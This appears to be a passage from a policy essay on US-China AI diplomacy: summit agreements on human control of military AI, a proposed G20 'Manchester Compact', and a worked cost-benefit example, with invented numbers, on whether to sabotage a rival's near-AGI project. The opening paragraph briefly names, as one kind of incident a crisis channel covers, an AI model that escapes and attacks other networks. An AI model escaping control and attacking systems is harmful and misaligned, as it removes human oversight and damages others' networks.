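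A channel is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The new channel also covers incidents, such as a model that escapes and attacks other networks. Nothing in the published descriptions would oblige Beijing to answer if Washington used it to ask how close a Chinese company was to AGI.

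Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said both that humans would take part in "any" military decision that AI makes and that AI would not act alone in "major" military actions. The difference matters for a ship's automatic defences, which may have only seconds to stop a missile. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

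Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is broader but vaguer. It could reduce the danger of a "flash war" between automated weapons if the two militaries turned it into specific rules, but it would not slow anyone's progress towards AGI.

Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, Washington had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced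 chips. The disputes over AI chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. It would give the United States and China a place to develop the ideas from their own talks, with other governments present. Unlike the draft treaty, it would not stop anyone from training a larger model, so it belongs with Mazarr's proposals for reassurance. A requirement to disclose risks might matter most for preparedness, if it covered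 unreleased models.

### A worked choice

Suppose that in January 2027 the president receives an intelligence report estimating a 25 percent chance that a Chinese developer is within six months of AGI. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Strategy | What it would advise now | A new fact that would change the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Race to be first | Give American developers more chips and electricity, and clear away whatever slows them | China's progress comes from stolen American models, so going faster would help China too |
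| Threaten sabotage | Tell Beijing privately where the red line is, but do not attack | Independent proof that AI is already running the developer's research, and that the project could not soon recover from an attack |
| Ride it out | Fix vulnerable networks, add spare computing capacity and check that the nuclear forces could survive | The Chinese model can defeat a defence on which American retaliation depends |
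| Restrain and reassure | Promise not to attack, ask how the developer controls its model and keep investing at home | Beijing is preparing an attack of its own, or one country is about to make a sudden military leap |
| Halt under inspection | Propose a temporary freeze on the largest training runs while negotiators arrange inspections | Beijing refuses all inspection, or analysts find an undeclared site |

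The sharpest disagreement is over whether to attack. Suppose that sabotage would cost the United States 60 units of harm if the report were false. If the report were true it would cost 40, because the attack might fail or start a wider war but would probably delay the Chinese project. Riding it out would cost 5 units if the report were false and L if it were true, where L is the harm of living with a Chinese AGI. Sabotage is then the better choice only if

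probability that the report is true > 55 ÷ (L + 15)

A president who thinks the country could cope, and so puts L at 45, would need to be 92 percent sure before attacking. One who expects a severe defeat, and puts L at 100, would need to be 48 percent sure. Neither would attack on a 25 percent chance. A president who fears permanent subjugation, and puts L at 300, would need to be only 17 percent sure, and so would attack at 25 percent.

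Even that president should wait for a second source. If the developer is equally likely to finish at any time in the six months, the chance that it will finish in the next two weeks is about 8 percent if the report is true, and about 2 percent overall, so waiting loses at most about 5 units. Suppose a second, independent source would raise an alarm 60 percent of the time if the report were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. An alarm would raise the probability that the report is true from 25 to 67 percent. No alarm would lower it to 13 percent, which is too low for an attack even when L is 300. Avoiding those mistaken attacks saves about 11 units on average, more than twice the loss from waiting.

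The calculation would change if the developer were reported to be two weeks from AGI instead of six months. It also depends on finding a second source in time without Beijing noticing the search. A president who had to act without one would be relying almost entirely on a guess about L, so officials should study in advance how well the country could live with a rival's AGI.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) hope to turn the argument between these camps into concrete plans. In January 2027 the common ground would be fairly large, because all five strategies are compatible with protecting American model weights, fixing the worst software flaws and asking Beijing a direct question. Officials could do all three on the day the report arrived.

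They could also learn the most useful new fact, what the best unreleased American model can do, without spying on anyone. If that model could already do what the report attributes to the Chinese one, China would not be about to gain a monopoly. Sabotage would then prevent little, and an American crash programme would be trying to build what an American company already had. To find out, the president would need only to know which companies to ask and to have the right to an answer.
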